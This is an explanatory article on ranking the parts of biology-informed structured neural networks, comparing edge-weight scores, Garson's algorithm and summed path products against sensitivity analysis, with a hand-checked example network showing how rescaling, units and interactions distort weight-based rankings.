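# Sensitivity analysis of structured neural networks and the limits of ranking by edge weight

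## Structured networks, and what it means to rank their parts

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small calculations, and training adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a set of examples. In a structured neural network, a plan fixed before training specifies which calculations can pass their results to which others. Biologists have built such networks by basing the plan on a catalogue of genes and cellular processes, so that each intermediate calculation is named after a gene or process in the cell.

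Once such a network predicts well, people want to know which of its parts matter, since a named part with a large influence looks like a discovery. Some rank the parts by edge weights, the learned strengths of the connections. Others use sensitivity analysis, which changes an input or an intermediate result and measures how much the output changes. These methods can produce very different rankings. Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, object that rankings by single edge weights tend to favor genes that researchers already know and miss genes whose effect depends on other genes. Judging that objection requires knowing what an edge weight is and what it means for a part to matter.

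### Units, weights and the mask

Each small calculation is a unit. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by its own edge weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation, the number it passes on. For a unit with three inputs the activation is σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b), where the w's are edge weights, b is the bias and σ is the fixed function. The traditional choice for σ was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Modern networks mostly use ReLU in their hidden layers, as Thapa, Kinali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks*, explain, and ReLU could hardly be simpler:

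ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A negative total becomes 0 and a positive total stays unchanged. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and no bias, inputs of 1 and 1 give a total of 1, so the activation is 1. Inputs of 1 and 3 give a total of −1, so the activation is 0.

That bend at zero causes most of the trouble with ranking, because it makes the effect of a weight depend on the values of the other inputs. Without it, a stack of units would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs, and we could put the inputs on a common scale and rank them by their coefficients.

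Units sit in layers. The inputs come first, the output comes last, and the layers between them are hidden. In a fully connected network every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. A structured network leaves most of these connections out, and one formula covers the whole layer:

h = σ((M∘W)x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs and h is the list of output activations. W is a table of edge weights with one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit, and b is the list of biases. The mask M is a fixed table of zeros and ones with the same shape as W. The sign ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a weight is unchanged where M has a 1 and becomes zero where M has a 0. Training can change the strength and sign of an allowed connection, but it cannot create a forbidden one. The notation varies slightly between groups. For example, *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers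 associated with cognitive decline* uses the same layer with rows and columns swapped.

Kontolati and colleagues use the mask more loosely. The mask determines which genetic markers reach a gene, but each gene has its own small fully connected network between it and its markers, with 128 hidden units in their maize model. As a result, there is no single edge weight between a marker and a gene to rank by.

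### What the constraint buys

The obvious advantage of a structured network is that it has fewer weights to train. The maize model takes in about 20,000 genetic markers for each trait and routes them through about 1,000 genes, but the data come from only 693 maize lines. Connecting every marker to every gene would require about 20 million weights. With so many weights and so few examples, a network can overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the data and then fails on new cases. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025), a review of 86 papers, describes the constraint as a trade-off in which the network can represent fewer functions but should generalize better to the system it was designed for.

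A simulation by Kontolati and colleagues supports this under favourable conditions. They generated data from a mathematical model of branching in plants, with 1,600 gene inputs, and trained networks on 500 to 20,000 examples. When there were fewer examples than inputs, the structured network had a lower error than both an unconstrained network and a linear model. As the number of examples grew, the unconstrained network's error fell to the same level as the structured network's. But the plan in this test came from the equations that produced the data, and no real catalogue of biology is that good. On the real maize data, the structured network beat the standard linear method in most comparisons, though not consistently in every maize population.

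Structured networks are not always more accurate. In *Interpretable neural networks prioritize cancer driver genes from genome-wide dependency landscapes*, Yin and Chen (2026) built a network based on Reactome, a database of biological pathways, to predict whether a given gene is mutated in a cancer cell line. The inputs were measurements of how much knocking out each gene harms the cells. Logistic regression, a random forest and an unconstrained network did about as well, and for some genes better. Yin and Chen instead justify their network by its interpretability, which seems the right justification.

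It is also uncertain whether basing a network's connections on biology improves its performance. In *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025), networks with randomly chosen connections did as well as networks wired by real pathways, so the benefit may come simply from having fewer connections. But Kontolati and colleagues cite earlier work in which randomizing the connections clearly hurt performance. Nobody has settled the question, and good predictions from a pathway network do not by themselves show that the pathways are the reason.

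The plan does reliably supply names for the units, but even these need careful interpretation. A gene-set unit receives signals only from the genes in that set, but training sets the weights to improve prediction. Thapa and colleagues point out that the unit may therefore not keep the biological meaning of its label. A unit for a set of fifty genes might end up depending on only two of them.

### DCell and its relatives

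DCell, which Ma and colleagues published in 2018, is the standard example. It predicts how well a yeast cell grows after some of its genes are deleted. Trey Ideker's laboratory at UC San Diego built it and called it a "visible" neural network. In an account for general readers, UC San Diego contrasted it with a "black box" whose workings nobody can follow. A visible neural network is a structured network whose hidden units stand for named entities, usually genes or pathways.

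DCell's structure follows the Gene Ontology, a large catalogue of cell processes and components, arranged from narrow terms to broad ones. The inputs record which genes are missing. Each gene feeds only the terms to which the catalogue assigns it, and each term feeds only the broader terms above it, up to a single root from which the network predicts growth. *Using interpretable deep learning to model cancer dependencies* describes a network for human cancer cells with the same upward flow, but with pathways in place of ontology terms. According to *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* (2019), a reader can interpret a prediction through the cellular subsystems that it activates. If the units for one subsystem have high activations after a particular deletion, one may infer that the deletion strongly affects that subsystem. DCell predicted growth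 about as well as an unconstrained network.

"One unit per process" is a simplification for some later networks. *Discovering the mechanism of action of drugs with a sparse explainable network* (Sada Del Real and Rubio, 2023) describes SparseGO, which predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs and gives each Gene Ontology term six units. Anyone who wants to rank terms must first decide how to turn six activations into one score. SparseGO also leaves out some terms. In the version that takes gene activity as input, a term stays only if it has at least five genes assigned to it and at least ten that differ from those of its child terms. When a term is removed, its genes and child terms pass to the terms above it. The removed term can't appear in a ranking, however much the process matters to the cell.

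The literature is hard to search because different groups call these networks visible, knowledge-guided or biologically informed. P-NET, a pathway network for prostate cancer, and the knowledge-primed networks for single-cell data belong to the same family. There are structured networks outside biology too. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) describes logical neural networks, in which each unit stands for a logical statement and its activation function carries out a logical operation. Additive networks give each input a small network of its own and sum the results. Some networks replace the single weight on each edge with a learned curve. Sparse language models are text-predicting networks in which training forces most weights to zero, leaving few enough connections to trace. They are structured only in a loose sense, because their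 wiring emerges from training instead of being designed beforehand.

### What a ranking can be about

The question "Which gene matters most?" can refer to three different parts of DCell. One is an edge, the connection between one gene and one process. Another is a hidden unit, which represents a process, whichever genes its signal came from. The third is an input, which represents a gene, with all its routes to the output taken together. The answers can differ, because a gene may feed a dozen processes through weak edges and still have a large total effect, and a strong edge may lead into a process that barely influences growth.

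A part's rank can also depend on whether the question concerns one case or the average case. Some genes are dispensable until another gene fails. Such a gene determines whether the cell grows in the few yeast strains that lack the other gene, but its average effect over a thousand strains could be close to zero. Reading DCell's activations after one deletion is a single-case analysis, whereas Kontolati and colleagues' gene scores are averages over a whole set of test plants and then over many trained networks. The average is probably more useful to a breeder than to a doctor with one patient.

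The most troublesome distinction is between a part's importance to the trained model and its importance in the world. Any score computed from a network measures only the first, so a ranking can describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the cell. Thapa and colleagues explain how this happens in a structured network. A typical gene belongs to many gene sets, and training may send its signal through any of them, whether or not they represent the real mechanism. If the real mechanism is missing from the catalogue, the signal will still reach the output through other sets, and those sets will score as important instead.

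A test by Yin and Chen shows that importance is hard to interpret even for inputs. Their network predicts whether a gene is mutated, and one of its inputs is how much losing that gene harms cells. They removed this input and measured performance again, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Performance rose from 0.873 to 0.896 for *KRAS*, a well-established cancer gene, and fell from 0.667 to 0.500 for *LATS2*. The prediction for *LATS2* therefore depended on the gene's own measurement, while the prediction for *KRAS* did not, because other genes provided enough information. This does not mean that losing *KRAS* makes no difference to a cancer cell. Yin and Chen describe even their overall score for each gene as a measure of association, not direct proof of causality.

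The main effect of an input is the part of the output that depends on that input alone, averaged over the others. An interaction is the part that no sum of functions of single inputs can reproduce. For example, suppose a staircase has a switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is on when the two switches are in different positions. Averaged over the two positions of the upper switch, the lamp is on half the time whether the lower switch is up or down, so the lower switch has no main effect. The same is true of the upper switch. All of the lamp's variation is therefore interaction, even though flipping either switch always changes the lamp. Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of one gene depends on another.

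### The example network

The staircase fits into a network small enough to check by hand. Call it the example network. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each of which is 0 or 1 with probability one half, independently of the others. Its hidden units are:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3)
- A = h1 − 2·h2
- B = h3

The output is y = A + 0.5·B. A and B can be thought of as two named pathways, where A receives only x1 and x2 and B receives only x3. The structured layer's mask has the rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the biases are 0, −1 and 0. The weights are set by hand, so we know exactly what the network computes. The eight possible inputs are equally likely.

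| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A is 1 exactly when x1 and x2 differ, as with the staircase lamp. The sum x1 + x2 can only be 0, 1 or 2. When the sum is 0, both h1 and h2 are 0, so A is 0. When it is 1, one input is on and the other off. Then h1 is 1 and h2 is still 0, because its bias cancels the sum, so A is 1. When the sum is 2, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, and the weight of −2 brings A back to 0.

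Switching x3 on adds 0.5 to y whatever x1 and x2 are, so its whole contribution is a main effect. By contrast, switching x1 on raises y by 1 if x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 if x2 is 1. The mask allows five of the nine possible connections in the first layer, and all five have weight 1.

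## Importance scores computed from the learned weights

Ranking a network's inputs by its learned weights requires no data and no further runs of the network. The common scores differ mainly in how much of the network they cover, from a single edge to every path between an input and the output.

The same notation works for all of them. Let wⱼᵢ be the edge weight from input i to hidden unit j, and let vⱼ be the weight from hidden unit j to the output. The example network has an extra layer, the pathways A and B, but they only add up what they receive, so we can fold them into the output. The output weights are then 1 for h1, −2 for h2 and 0.5 for h3.

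### One edge, or all the edges leaving an input

The simplest score is the size of one edge weight, |wⱼᵢ|. In the example network, all five allowed first-layer edges have weight 1, so they tie. The score omits the edge's sign and everything after the first hidden unit.

An input usually has many edges, so a ranking of inputs needs some way to combine their weights. In *Detecting SNP markers discriminating horse breeds by deep learning*, Manzoori, Khaltabadi Farahani and colleagues (2023) looked for a small set of SNPs, places where the DNA of individual horses differs by one letter, that would identify a horse's breed. Each SNP had 40 edges into the first hidden layer, and its score was the largest of the 40 weights in absolute value. They argue that first-layer weights matter most because everything in the later layers is a function of them. But training sets the later weights separately,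 and those weights can reverse a ranking. If the weight on the edge from B to the output were 50 instead of 0.5, x3 would dominate the example network, even though every first-layer weight would still be 1.

A slightly fuller score is the norm, or length, of the whole list of edges leaving an input:

‖wᵢ‖ = √(Σⱼ wⱼᵢ²)

The norm is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, for x1 and x2, and 1 for x3. So x1 and x2 now rank above x3, but only because the mask gives them two edges each and x3 one. In a visible neural network, a gene that the catalogue lists under sixteen processes, with a weight of 0.25 on each edge, gets the same norm as a gene with one edge of weight 1. Heavily studied genes tend to have more catalogue entries, which may be one reason weight-based rankings favour genes that researchers already know. The norm also omits every weight after the first layer.

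### Garson's algorithm

In 1991 G. David Garson proposed a score that brings in the output weights. It works in three steps. First, at each hidden unit, take the absolute values of the incoming weights and turn them into shares that add up to 1. Next, multiply each share by the absolute value of the unit's output weight. Then add up the results for each input and convert the totals to percentages. Before the conversion to percentages, the score of input i is:

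Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · |wⱼᵢ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ|

In the example network, x1 and x2 each have half of h1 and half of h2, while x3 has all of h3. The total for x1 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, and the total for x2 is the same. The total for x3 is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing each total by their sum of 3.5 gives importance scores of about 43%, 43% and 14%.

Two different formulas are called Garson's formula. The second divides each product |vⱼwⱼᵢ| by the sum of such products at the same hidden unit. The output weight vⱼ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so every hidden unit counts equally, however little the output depends on it. In the example network, this version gives each input a score of exactly one third.

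Whether the output weights cancel can change which input ranks first. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, trained a network with six hidden units to predict how fast a pair of enzymes removes a dye from water. Its inputs were the ratio of the two enzymes, the concentration of dye and the concentration of the reaction's product. When the output weights cancel, dye concentration ranks first with 52% and the enzyme ratio last with 21%. When they stay in, the enzyme ratio ranks first with 55% and dye concentration second with 38%. The rankings differ because, in the weights they published, one hidden unit has an output weight of 12.8 and the other five have output weights smaller than 0.7. That unit supplies about 90% of the total when the output weights stay in, but only one sixth when they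 cancel.

Ding and colleagues treat the formula in which the output weights cancel as Garson's original and the other as a later correction. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, also print a formula in which they cancel. Anyone who reads "importance by Garson's algorithm" in a paper has to check which formula the paper used.

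Both formulas discard signs. Beck points out in *NeuralNetTools*, the manual for a package in the statistical language R, that the result therefore cannot show whether an input raises or lowers the output. Worse, when two routes cancel each other, both still count in full. Suppose two hidden units compute the same thing, and the output adds one and subtracts the other. An input that feeds only these two units has no effect on the output, but Garson's algorithm would still give it a positive score. The algorithm also applies only to networks with one hidden layer, so it cannot be applied directly to DCell, where signals pass through many levels of the Gene Ontology.

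### Summed path products

Julian Olden and Donald Jackson proposed the connection-weight method in 2002. It keeps the signs. For each route from an input to the output, multiply the edge weights along the way to get the path product, then add up the path products of all the routes. With one hidden layer the score is:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ · wⱼᵢ

In the example network, x1 has a route through h1 with path product 1 × 1 = 1 and a route through h2 with path product 1 × (−2) = −2, so its score is 1 + (−2) = −1. The score of x2 is also −1, and the score of x3 is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The same rule works for any number of hidden layers, and in a structured network the forbidden routes contribute zero. The scores have arbitrary units, so Beck advises against comparing them between models.

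| Score on the example network | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single edge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Norm of outgoing edges | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Garson, output weights cancelled | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Garson, output weights kept | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Summed path products | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The connection-weight method has a real mathematical justification, though only for networks without bends. Suppose every activation function is linear, so that σ(z) = z. Each hidden unit is then hⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ, and the output is y = Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ + c, where c is the output's bias. Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

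y = Σᵢ (Σⱼ vⱼwⱼᵢ) xᵢ + (Σⱼ vⱼbⱼ + c)

The first bracket is Cᵢ, and the second is a constant. Cᵢ is therefore the true coefficient of xᵢ, and raising xᵢ by 1 changes y by exactly Cᵢ, whatever the other inputs are. Each additional linear layer multiplies the signal by another table of weights. An entry in the product of these tables is again the sum of the path products, with one path for each possible chain of intermediate units, so the result holds at any depth. Mendez and colleagues use the one-layer case to connect networks to linear regression.

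Without its ReLUs, the example network would compute

y = (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5·x3 = 2 − x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3

and the scores of −1, −1 and 0.5 would be exactly right. With the ReLUs they are right only for x3. The score of x1 matches its effect only when x2 is on, and its average effect is zero.

This happens because the summed path product in a ReLU network is the slope of the output in the region where every hidden unit is switched on. Some inputs to a small network may fall in that region, as they do in the example network when x1 + x2 is greater than 1. In a large network, there may be no real input that switches on every unit at once, in which case the score describes conditions that never occur.

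The enzyme network shows that the sign of a score can be wrong. Ding and colleagues report summed path products of 28.0 for the enzyme ratio, 10.2 for the dye and −3.6 for the product. When they varied the inputs and plotted the network's predictions, the predicted rate fell as the dye concentration rose, which matched their experiments. The dye's positive score suggests the opposite. A single positive or negative score also cannot describe the effect of the enzyme ratio, because in the experiments the reaction was fastest at a ratio of 1:5 and slower on both sides of it.

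Cancellation can also give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. If the weight from h2 in the example network is −1 instead of −2, A is 1 whenever x1 or x2 is on, including when both are. The summed path product of x1 is then 1 − 1 = 0, which would place it below x3 at 0.5. But switching x1 on raises y by 1 when x2 is off and by 0 when x2 is on, an average of 0.5, the same as for x3. Garson's algorithm, with the output weights kept, does better here, giving 40% each to x1 and x2 and 20% to x3.

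None of these scores uses the biases. A small set of weights in Beck's manual, meant only to demonstrate the software, illustrates the problem. There are two inputs and two hidden units, and the first hidden unit has a bias of 13.12. If the hidden units are sigmoids and the inputs are of ordinary size, a bias that large keeps the unit's activation almost exactly at 1, so the inputs have almost no effect through it. The first input has a weight of 1.49 into this unit. Mostly because of that edge, the first input's summed path product is −0.93, against −0.21 for the second, and Garson's algorithm with the output weights kept gives the first input 68% of the importance. But the inputs affect the output almost entirely through the second hidden unit, where their weights are −0.19 and −0.16, so their effects are nearly equal.

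### What a zero edge proves

An input can have large weights and still not matter to the output. However, if every path from an input to the output contains an edge with weight zero, the output cannot depend on that input.

We can show this by marking the input and every unit it can reach through non-zero edges. The output is unmarked because every path to it from the input contains a zero-weight edge. Any edge from a marked unit to an unmarked one must have weight zero, or the receiving unit would be marked too. The unmarked units therefore receive nothing from the marked ones, so their activations, including the output's, stay the same when the input changes. The argument doesn't depend on the activation functions or the biases, so unlike the result about path products, it holds for every network of this kind.

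This requires a zero weight on every path, which is a stronger condition than the path products adding up to zero. In the modified example above, the path products of x1 add up to zero although x1 affects the output. The sum of their absolute values is zero only when every path contains a zero weight. Garson's algorithm has the same property if the output weights are kept. The version in which the output weights cancel does not, since it can give a large share of the importance to an input whose only hidden unit has an output weight of zero.

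Ordinary training almost never produces a weight of exactly zero. To make use of the result, one has to change the training. A common way is to add a penalty on the norm of the edges leaving each input, so that training minimizes

prediction error + λ · Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty on squared weights would weaken as the weights shrank and leave many of them small but not zero. The pull of the norm penalty stays constant however short the list of weights becomes, so if the data give too little reason to keep an input, all its edges can go to zero together. In practice the training procedure shortens each list by a fixed amount at every step and sets it to zero if it is already shorter than that.

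Neural Granger causality applies this to time series. One series "Granger-causes" a second if the past of both predicts the second better than the second's own past does alone. The method trains a separate network to predict each series from the past values of all the series, and penalizes the first-layer edge weights from each input series as a group. If every weight in a group reaches zero, the prediction cannot depend on that series.

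LassoNet achieves the same result by adding a direct edge from each input to the output and penalizing the absolute weight of that edge. It also limits the size of each of the input's first-layer weights to a fixed multiple of that absolute weight. When the direct edge's weight reaches zero, the first-layer weights must also be zero, so the input has no remaining path to the output. Raising the penalty removes more inputs.

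Both methods are sound ways to find inputs that the trained model does not use. A discarded input may still matter outside the model, since when two genes carry nearly the same information, training may keep either one and drop the other. The penalties also don't make the ranking of the remaining inputs reliable, because their weights still depend on the scales of the inputs and hidden units.

### Tests against a known answer

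The best-known test of these scores is a 2004 study by Olden, Michael Joy and Russell Death. They used simulated data, so they knew the true importance of each input and could check how well the connection-weight method, Garson's algorithm and other methods then in use recovered it from a trained network. According to Beck, the connection-weight method consistently beat Garson's algorithm. Manzoori and colleagues report that the connection-weight method was the best overall and Garson's algorithm was the worst.

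That result has been influential, but Manzoori and colleagues also say that the simulated data contained mostly linear relationships. A network that has learned a linear relationship behaves much like a linear network, so its summed path products are close to the true coefficients for the reason proved above. The study therefore tested the connection-weight method where it was most likely to succeed. It is stronger evidence against Garson's algorithm, which did poorly on an easy problem, than for using path products on a network with many interactions.

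Teaching material has the same bias. The practice data in Beck's package are linear combinations of three inputs. *Opening the black box of neural networks*, a tutorial for clinicians, demonstrates Garson's algorithm on invented patients whose deaths follow a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Readers who try the scores on such data will probably trust them too much.

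Later comparisons disagree with the 2004 result. As Manzoori and colleagues summarize them, Fischer found Garson's rankings more stable and reliable than path products on nonlinear data, including quadratic curves and interactions, while Ibrahim found both methods among the weakest. Fischer's result makes sense because path products can cancel. For example, a network can build a V-shaped curve as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two path products are 1 and −1, which add up to zero even though x completely determines the output. Garson's algorithm ignores the signs, so it still gives x a positive score. Neither method is reliable in general, and which one ranks inputs better depends on the shape of the relationship, which is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

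Tests on real data are harder to interpret because nobody knows the right ranking. Mendez and colleagues trained a network to distinguish 43 patients with gastric cancer from 40 healthy people using 52 substances in their urine, and compared it with partial least squares, a standard linear method. The summed path products had a correlation of 0.85 with the linear model's coefficients, and Garson's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with its own measure of importance. On new cases, the network scored 0.90 and the linear model 0.89, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, so the network had probably learned something close to a linear function. Mendez and colleagues take the correlations as a sign that both importance scores are valid, but they are little evidence of how the scores would perform on a network that had learned a clearly nonlinear function.

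In the horse study, Manzoori and colleagues ranked SNPs by the largest first-layer edge, by Garson's algorithm and by summed path products. They then used a separate statistical method to test how well the top SNPs from each list could assign 795 horses to 37 breeds. Surprisingly, the crudest score, the largest edge, did best with 100 SNPs and the loosest standard of proof. Its SNPs placed 78% of the horses correctly, compared with 34% for path products and 32% for Garson's algorithm. With 350 SNPs, all three reached about 98%.

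This is weak support for ranking by single edges, since the largest-edge scores came from a network with two hidden layers and the other scores came from a network with one. Either the score or the network could explain the difference. The test also measured whether the chosen SNPs were useful to a different method, which is a reasonable goal for a breeder but doesn't show that the score described the network correctly. The study does show how much the choice of score matters. Garson's algorithm and path products shared only 185 of their top 460 SNPs, and Garson's algorithm and the largest edge shared only 120.

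### Garson's score in recent work

Despite these problems, researchers still publish conclusions based on Garson's algorithm. In *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, Kiasadr, Sajjadi and Baghayeri (2025) trained networks to measure two similar pollutants, 2-nitrophenol and 4-nitrophenol, from two electrical currents. They report that each pollutant's own current was the more important input for measuring it, and they take this as a sign that the modelling worked.

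The paper also prints the weights, so we can check the scores. For 4-nitrophenol, the reported shares of 36% and 64% match the formula in which the output weights cancel. The formula that keeps the output weights gives 33% and 67%, which is little different. For 2-nitrophenol, the paper reports 59% for its own current and 41% for the other. The cancelling formula gives an even split from the printed weights, and the formula that keeps the output weights gives 44% and 56%, which reverses the order. The table may contain a misprint, but the published ranking doesn't follow from the printed weights.

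In *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality*, Hu, Song and Peng (2026) trained a network on 10,885 questionnaires from Wuhan to predict people's happiness from their ratings of 54 features of city life. They scored the features with Garson's algorithm and based recommendations for city policy partly on the scores. The formula they print contains only one layer of weights, so it matches neither of the usual versions. They rank eight broad categories by adding up the scores of the features in each, which favors categories with more features. "Ecological habitability" covers seven of the 54 features and scored 11.7%, less than the 13% it would have received if every feature had scored the same.

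The two highest categories, health and comfort and safety, together received 43% of the total score. Garson's algorithm doesn't measure how much of the variance in a model's predictions each input explains, so this score doesn't support Hu and colleagues' statement that the two categories explain 43% of it. In the example network, x3 accounts for 20% of the variance of y but has a Garson score of 14%. The other 80% comes entirely from the interaction between x1 and x2. Neither of these inputs accounts for any of the variance on its own, but each has a Garson score of 43%.

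## Why a large edge weight need not mean a large effect

Weight-based scores can go wrong even without interactions. In the example network, x3 takes part in no interaction, yet we can give its first edge any positive weight without changing what the network computes.

### Rescaling

This is possible because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c. Take a hidden unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v. Multiply w and b by c, and divide v by c. The unit then contributes

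(v/c) · ReLU(c(w·x + b)) = (v/c) · c · ReLU(w·x + b) = v · ReLU(w·x + b)

to the next layer, exactly as before. If the unit has several outgoing edges, we divide all of them by c. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves line by line that this works for a unit in any hidden layer.

Now apply it to the example network with c = 100. The edge from x3 to h3 goes from 1 to 100, and the edge from B to y goes from 0.5 to 0.005. When x3 is on, h3 and B are both 100 instead of 1, and y still rises by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. All eight rows of the table of inputs and outputs are the same as before, but the importance scores of x3 are not:

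| Score of x3 | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single edge | 1 | 100 |
| Norm of outgoing edges | 1 | 100 |
| Garson, output weights cancelled | 33% | 33% |
| Garson, output weights kept | 14% | 0.2% |
| Summed path products | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ranking by single edges now puts x3 far ahead of x1 and x2, whose edges still have weight 1. Garson's algorithm with the output weights kept moves x3 in the opposite direction, because turning the incoming weights into shares removes the factor of 100 on the first edge, while the output weight is now 100 times smaller. The version in which the output weights cancel doesn't change. The path product stays at 0.5 because the two weight changes cancel. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) uses this property of path products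 for ReLU networks with any wiring that has no loops, which includes structured networks. The mask doesn't prevent this rescaling, since a forbidden connection's weight of zero is still zero after being multiplied by c.

*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the family of equivalent networks, which has one free scale for every hidden unit. We can't determine these scales from the network's predictions. If two genes feed the same hidden unit, rescaling multiplies both edges by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. But in a visible neural network two genes often feed different processes, and then rescaling can make either edge the larger one. In higher layers, we can't safely compare even two edges into the same unit, because the processes they come from can be rescaled separately. Sigmoid units don't have this exact freedom, though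 they have most of the other problems below.

A user named rboire asked on the forum for the statistics package SAS about measuring the importance of variables from a network's weights. A SAS employee advised against it because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how much rescaling can change a ranking of hidden units by weight. He rescaled each unit in the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, which changed the outputs by less than 0.00001. He selected the half of the units with the largest weights before and after rescaling, then divided the number of units in both selections by the number in either. Two random halves would score about one third. The scores were 0.36 for a small network and 0.35 for a deeper one, so the selections overlapped essentially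 no more than they would by chance. With factors between 0.1 and 10, the scores were only slightly higher, at 0.38 and 0.36. Asiaee chose these factors himself, so the test doesn't measure how uneven the scales are when training ends.

### Units of measurement

The scale of an input depends on the units in which it is recorded. Suppose x1 in the example network is a dose of 0 or 1 gram. Recorded in milligrams, it is 0 or 1,000, so each of its edge weights must fall from 1 to 0.001 for the network to compute the same function. x1 and x2 still play identical roles, but the largest edge weight of x2 is now a thousand times that of x1. Garson's algorithm with the output weights kept gives x2 about 86% of the importance and x1 about 0.1%. The summed path product doesn't change when hidden units are rescaled, but this change of units shrinks it for x1 from −1 to −0.001.

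The usual fix is to standardise each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. An input with weight w and standard deviation s then has weight w·s. In grams, x1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its standardised weight is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. In milligrams, it has a standard deviation of 500, so its standardised weight is still 0.001 × 500 = 0.5. Standardised weights don't depend on the choice of units, so anyone who ranks inputs by weight should at least standardise them first.

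But standardisation also favours inputs that vary more across the population, which may not be what the researcher intended. Suppose one mutation occurs in half of all patients and another in 1% of them, and each raises a risk score by 1 in the patients who carry it. The common mutation has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the rare one about 0.1, so the common mutation gets a standardised weight five times as large. That is reasonable for explaining differences across the population, but misleading for a patient who carries the rare mutation. A mutation's standardised weight also depends on who is in the data, since it changes with how common the mutation is.

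Standardising the inputs also does not determine the scale of the hidden units. In the example network, all three inputs have the same standard deviation, but we can still rescale h3 by 100.

### How much the sending unit varies

An edge carries differences between samples only if the activation of the unit behind it varies. Suppose a unit has an activation between 4.99 and 5.01 in every sample and an outgoing weight of 20. It adds about 100 to the next unit's input, but nearly all of this is a constant that could be included in that unit's bias. Its contribution varies by only 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 across samples. A unit with an activation that ranges from 0 to 2 and an outgoing weight of 1 changes the next unit's input by up to 2, which is five times as much, even though its weight is one twentieth as large.

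It might seem better to rank units by how much they vary and ignore the weights, but that fails for the same reason. After rescaling, h3 varies 100 times as much as before and its outgoing weight is 100 times smaller. In Asiaee's test, selecting units by the variance of their activations (the square of the standard deviation) did no better than selecting them by weight. What works is to multiply the two together. Asiaee scores a unit by

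variance of its activation × sum of its squared outgoing weights

For h3, this score is 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625 in the original network and 2,500 × 0.005² = 0.0625 in the rescaled one. Ranking by this score selected the same units before and after every rescaling. When the output is a weighted sum of the units being scored, the score also equals the average squared change in the output from replacing a unit's activation with its average. But computing the score requires data, so it lacks the main convenience of ranking by weights.

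### Inactive and saturated units

A signal can also stop at the receiving unit. If we change the weight of the edge from x3 to h3 to 50 and give h3 a bias of −50, then h3 = ReLU(50·x3 − 50), which is 0 whether x3 is off or on. x3 now has no effect, even though its edge is 50 times heavier than any other in the first layer. The summed path product is an even worse guide to x3's effect than before, because it rises to 50 × 0.5 = 25.

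Gonon and colleagues give a formula for the output of a ReLU network that shows what the path product leaves out. The output is the sum, over all paths whose units are all active, of the path product times the input where the path starts. A bias counts as a path that starts at its own unit with an input of 1. In the original example network, when only x1 is on, h2 is inactive, so only the path from x1 through h1 contributes, and y = 1. When x1 and x2 are both on, their four paths contribute 1, −2, 1 and −2, and the bias of h2 contributes (−1) × (−2) = 2, so y = 0. The output therefore depends on both the path products and which units are active, and the latter depends on the biases and the data.

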